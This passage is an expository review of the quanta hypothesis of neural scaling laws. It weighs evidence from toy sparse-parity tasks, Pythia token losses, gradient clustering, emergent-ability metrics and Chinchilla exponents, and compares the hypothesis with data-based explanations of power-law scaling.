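The priority rule predicts that a network will learn the child before the parent when the child is frequent enough to outweigh its extra difficulty. By this rule, most of the children would be two to five times as hard to learn as their parents. Learning the parent first therefore helps, but a network can learn the child directly with enough examples. In a separate hierarchy with 60 subtasks and more levels, frequency accounted for most of the differences in learning time, and each extra level added only about 14%.

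A related experiment followed the loss on polygenic samples, whose prediction depends on more than one quantum. Each of its 32 subtasks was the NAND of a single bit and a three-bit parity shared with seven other subtasks. A network that has learned neither input can predict 1 with probability 3/4, for a loss of 0.81 bits. Learning one input lowers the loss to 0.5 bits. On the subtask examined closely, the network had learned the single bit by step 750, and the loss stayed near 0.5 bits until it learned the shared parity more than 10,000 steps later. In a single sparse parity, by contrast, using only some of the relevant bits doesn't lower the loss.

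The study also measured scaling exponents on deeper trees, for α = 0.20, 0.25 and 0.339. The exponents for parameters were 0.203, 0.259 and 0.320, all close to α. There were only 504 subtasks, but the design limits the distortion from using a finite number. At α = 0.20, the 256 subtasks at the lowest level make up half of all samples, the same share that this level and all those below it would have in an infinite tree. This may help explain why the exponents fit better than those of the 2023 experiment.

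The evidence on data is weaker. The slopes missed the prediction by more, and they come from one long training run for each α. "Data" here means the number of fresh examples processed, so the runs test the effect of longer training, not of a larger fixed dataset. The slopes also depend heavily on which part of the curve one fits:

| α | Predicted slope | Whole range | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
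| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.339 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

In all three runs, the curve was steeper than predicted at first and shallower later, so the rough agreement over the whole range is partly due to these opposite errors averaging out.

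## How far language models resemble the toy task

Nobody has a list of the subtasks involved in predicting text, as the experimenter does for multitask sparse parity, so the evidence that language models learn in quanta is indirect.

### The loss on single tokens

If predicting text were like the toy task, the loss on any one prediction would stay level as models grew, then drop once. Michaud and colleagues checked this on Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They ran seven models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of unseen text and recorded the loss for predicting each token. The average loss of the six smallest models fell as a power law with α_N ≈ 0.083. They left out the largest model, which did not fit this trend.

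On some tokens the loss drops at one particular model size, but on most it improves at several sizes. The Pythia losses also don't fall into two groups as they do in the toy task, where a half-trained network has a loss near 1 bit on one group of examples and near zero on the other. Losses near zero are the most common, and larger models reach them on more tokens, but these tokens add little to the average. Most of the average comes from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, which means the model gave them a probability between 1/32 and about 1/1,000.

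Michaud and colleagues interpret tokens whose loss falls in a single drop as monogenic and tokens whose loss falls gradually as polygenic. Each quantum that helps predict a polygenic token would lower the token's loss a little at the model size where that quantum first appears.

The problem with this reading is that it can fit any falling curve, since enough small steps add up to any shape. A sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as many. Michaud and colleagues conceded that it could be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process, and they called the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest. They also warned that some of the sharp drops might be noise, because they had only one model of each size. Training models from several random seeds would show whether a drop was real.

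Michaud made that comparison in 2026 and found that many of the apparent jumps were partial progress that varied by seed. Variation between seeds is not necessarily evidence against quanta, since small networks trained on parities also differ in which subtasks they learn. Partial progress is harder to reconcile with quanta, because a parity allows almost none. The tokens that looked most like the toy task in 2023 are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed.

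### Splitting the loss by direction

A better test of the polygenic reading would separate the quanta that contribute to one token's loss. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) try to do this by splitting each token's loss according to how the weights move.

A training step moves all the weights at once, but the move can be split into smaller moves in perpendicular directions. Each direction's contribution to the change in a token's loss is approximately the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these contributions over training gives a separate loss curve for every token and direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss surface curved most sharply at successive points in training, discarded those in which the average loss rose overall, and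 grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

They first applied the method to a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Predicting a digit of the sum can take two skills, adding the digits in that column and carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they recovered the digit positions but not carrying. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, 97% of the tokens in the purest group did. Over a third of these groups also had a sudden change after the ordinary loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

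The second test used a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Some groups changed suddenly along one of the directions even though their ordinary loss curves were smooth, as the polygenic reading predicts.

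The addition result is stronger than the Wikipedia result because the skills were known in advance. For Wikipedia, the researchers had to describe the groups after finding them, and there are many ways to choose the directions. Along some directions, one group of phrases improved while a grammatically similar group got worse. The theory doesn't account for this, since it assumes each quantum only lowers the loss. The method also requires frequent snapshots of the weights and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, so it hasn't been tested on large models.

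### Finding quanta by their gradients

The quanta hypothesis also requires the frequencies of the quanta to follow a particular power law, so sudden changes alone are not enough to confirm it. To estimate these frequencies, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by their gradients. If a network uses the same mechanism for two predictions, the two losses should depend on the same weights in a similar way, so their gradients should be similar, whereas predictions that use different mechanisms should have gradients with little in common.

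Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model gave a probability above 90%, leaving out many that it could have copied from earlier in the text. They computed the gradient of the loss for each token and measured the angle between each pair of gradients. They then used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, to group tokens whose gradients had small angles between them.

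Many of the groups made sense. One contained continuations of numerical sequences, where the tokens differed but the rule was the same. Most groups involved a single token, usually predicted for the same reason each time. In a model trained on simple stories, one group contained commas after phrases such as "a few moments later".

The researchers then ranked the groups by size. On logarithmic axes, a power law in the frequencies gives a line of slope −(α+1), so α_N ≈ 0.083 implies a slope of about −1.08. They didn't know the right number of groups, so they tried many numbers and fitted a line along the upper edge of the resulting curves, between ranks 100 and 1,000. The fitted line had a slope of −1.24.

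Michaud and colleagues checked the method on multitask sparse parity, where the true frequencies are known. They trained a network with α = 0.4 and clustered 10,000 examples that it had learned to predict. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike on average than gradients from different subtasks, but the slope was about −1.1 instead of −1.4. In a second check, which used random numbers as gradients, the errors were around 0.2.

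| Data | Expected slope | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask sparse parity, α = 0.4 | −1.4 | about −1.1 |
| Text, smallest Pythia model | −1.08 | −1.24 |

Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and concluded that the language-model result was roughly compatible with their theory. But an error of 0.2 in either direction allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, so the result is compatible with many other possibilities too, and the error on the toy task was even larger. If the method flattened the slope for text as much as it did for parities, the true slope would be about −1.5.

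The researchers picked tokens that the model predicted confidently, because these were more likely to be monogenic. Such tokens contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so the clusters can show that a small model has recognisable skills but provide little evidence about the missing skills that account for most of the loss.

### Are the jumps in test scores real?

The abrupt gains that first made scaling puzzling were in test scores, not in the loss on single tokens. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sharp gains can come from the metric. For example, a five-token answer might count as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 then gets the full answer right about 3% of the time. At 0.8 this rises to 33%, and at 0.95 to 77%. Steady improvement on each token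 therefore looks like a sudden gain in the ability to answer. The gain looks gradual if the score gives partial credit.

Multiple-choice tests are a harder case for this argument, because the answer is a single letter and errors can't compound. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the metric for these tests is also abrupt, since a model gets credit only when it ranks the right option first. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) responded in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by scoring these tests on the probability given to the correct option. Performance still stayed at chance until a model's average loss on text fell below a certain level, and then rose. The metric therefore explains some jumps but probably not all of them.

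The objection doesn't apply to multitask sparse parity, whose jumps appear in the cross-entropy loss itself. Still, jumps in language-model test scores are poor evidence for quanta, and the theory doesn't depend on such jumps. According to Michaud and colleagues, a test score will rise suddenly if the test relies on one quantum or on several of similar rank, and gradually if it relies on quanta that are far apart in rank.

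### A common order of skills

The quanta hypothesis also implies that different models should learn the same things in roughly the same order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tracked each model's accuracy on 91 small tasks over the first trillion tokens of training, or as many as the model had, and noted when it first exceeded 80% on each task.

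The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by simple changes such as converting text to capitals, then plurals and other word forms, then translation. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Some of the models had trained on very different mixtures of text and code.

Of the 91 tasks, 38 were composites, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than either component. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. Similarly, in parity datasets with prerequisites, models usually learn the simpler subtask first but don't have to.

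Liu and colleagues could also predict the composite tasks' learning curves fairly well from those of tasks that produced similar activity inside the model (the average R² per model was between 0.68 and 0.84). Their predictions had larger errors when they used only the simple tasks. Skills in language models thus seem to develop in related groups, unlike the independent subtasks of multitask sparse parity.

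These results don't show that the skills are discrete, because the study measured the order in which models learned them, not how abruptly they did. The common order also largely depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. When the researchers instead used a fraction of each model's own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. The metric problem also applies here. If a composite answer is right only when both steps are right, its accuracy will tend to cross 80% later than either step's, even if every skill improves smoothly. The study also did not test the quanta hypothesis's prediction that the order follows how often each skill appears in the training text.

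### What the measured exponents say

The theory makes one numerical prediction that requires no list of quanta. Since α_N = α and α_D = α/(α+1), any language model should satisfy

α_D = α_N / (1 + α_N).

If language models resemble the toy task, their data exponent should always be smaller than their parameter exponent. The best-known measurements come from Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the loss as a fixed floor plus two terms, one falling with parameters and the other with data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the data from a published graph, found that the original formula fitted it poorly, and re-estimated the exponents.

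| Fit | α_N | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The original Chinchilla exponents are close to the prediction, but the two from the refit are not, and they are in the wrong order, as are the 2020 exponents. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from a range of earlier studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict the theory. Their own Pythia measurements differ from the prediction in the other direction. With α_N ≈ 0.083, the exponent for training steps should be about 0.077, but they found it to be between 0.037 and 0.06.

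The 2020 exponents differ so much from Chinchilla's partly because the 2020 formula has no term for the loss floor. The quanta theory concerns the loss above the floor, so Chinchilla's larger exponents may be the relevant ones. In that case the expected slope for the clusters is about −1.34 instead of −1.08, and the measured slope of −1.24 fits the new value at least as well.

A mismatch in the exponents would not refute the theory either, because its assumptions can be adjusted. Under the domino model of learning with Adam, the exponent for training steps equals α_N. The Chinchilla models saw most of their data only once, so more data also meant more steps, and the refitted exponents for parameters and data are indeed nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.37. Another option is to assume that rarer quanta take up more parameters, in proportion to k^δ. Setting α = 0.59 and δ = 0.68 then reproduces both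 refitted exponents, but two adjustable numbers can match almost any two measurements.

In January 2026 Michaud proposed a weaker version of the conjecture, the "weak quanta hypothesis", and admitted that no clean experiment could now refute the theory. The Pythia results illustrate the difficulty. Without an independent way to identify quanta, researchers can always attribute a smooth curve to there being many quanta, and an unexpected exponent to the resources each one requires.

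### Where the power law might come from

The quanta hypothesis does not explain why the frequencies follow a power law. Two other theories attribute scaling laws to the structure of data.

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, models data using percolation theory, the mathematics of random connections. Linking neighbouring points at random produces many separate clusters when links are sparse and one dominant cluster when they are dense. Near the transition, the cluster sizes follow a power law. Separate clusters of data act as quanta in this model, so Brill derives their power-law frequencies instead of assuming them. The quanta theory describes only the regime with many separate clusters. When one large cluster dominates, learning is more like fitting a smooth surface in ever finer detail, which is an older explanation of scaling laws.

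Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do without quanta altogether. They start from two properties of text:

- Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty above its minimum falls as n^−γ.
- The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−β.

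A model can use a correlation only if it stands out from chance patterns in the training data. With D tokens, these chance patterns have a size of about D^−1/2, so the furthest usable distance is the one at which n^−β equals D^−1/2. It grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the loss above the floor falls as

D^(−γ/(2β)).

On TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers measured γ ≈ 0.325 and β ≈ 0.88, which gives α_D ≈ 0.185. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, α_D was 0.141. Both values agreed with the learning curves of transformers trained from scratch, to within 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.025 for WikiText.

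This is a much stricter test than any the quanta theory has passed on text, because nobody adjusted the exponents to fit the learning curves. Cagnetta and colleagues did estimate γ from the losses of trained models, so the test isn't wholly independent of neural networks, but different architectures gave consistent values. Their theory covers only the data exponent, and the experiments reached distances of only a few tens of tokens. Nobody knows whether it holds for models trained on trillions of tokens that can process whole books at once.

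The two accounts are not strictly incompatible. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, each distance becomes useful only above its own data threshold, much as each parity is learned only above its own threshold. But the theory does not require the frequencies of separate skills to follow a power law. They also cite work on random walks on graphs in which the loss follows a power law although the data have no explicit power-law structure. A power law in language-model loss is therefore weak evidence that text contains quanta with power-law frequencies.
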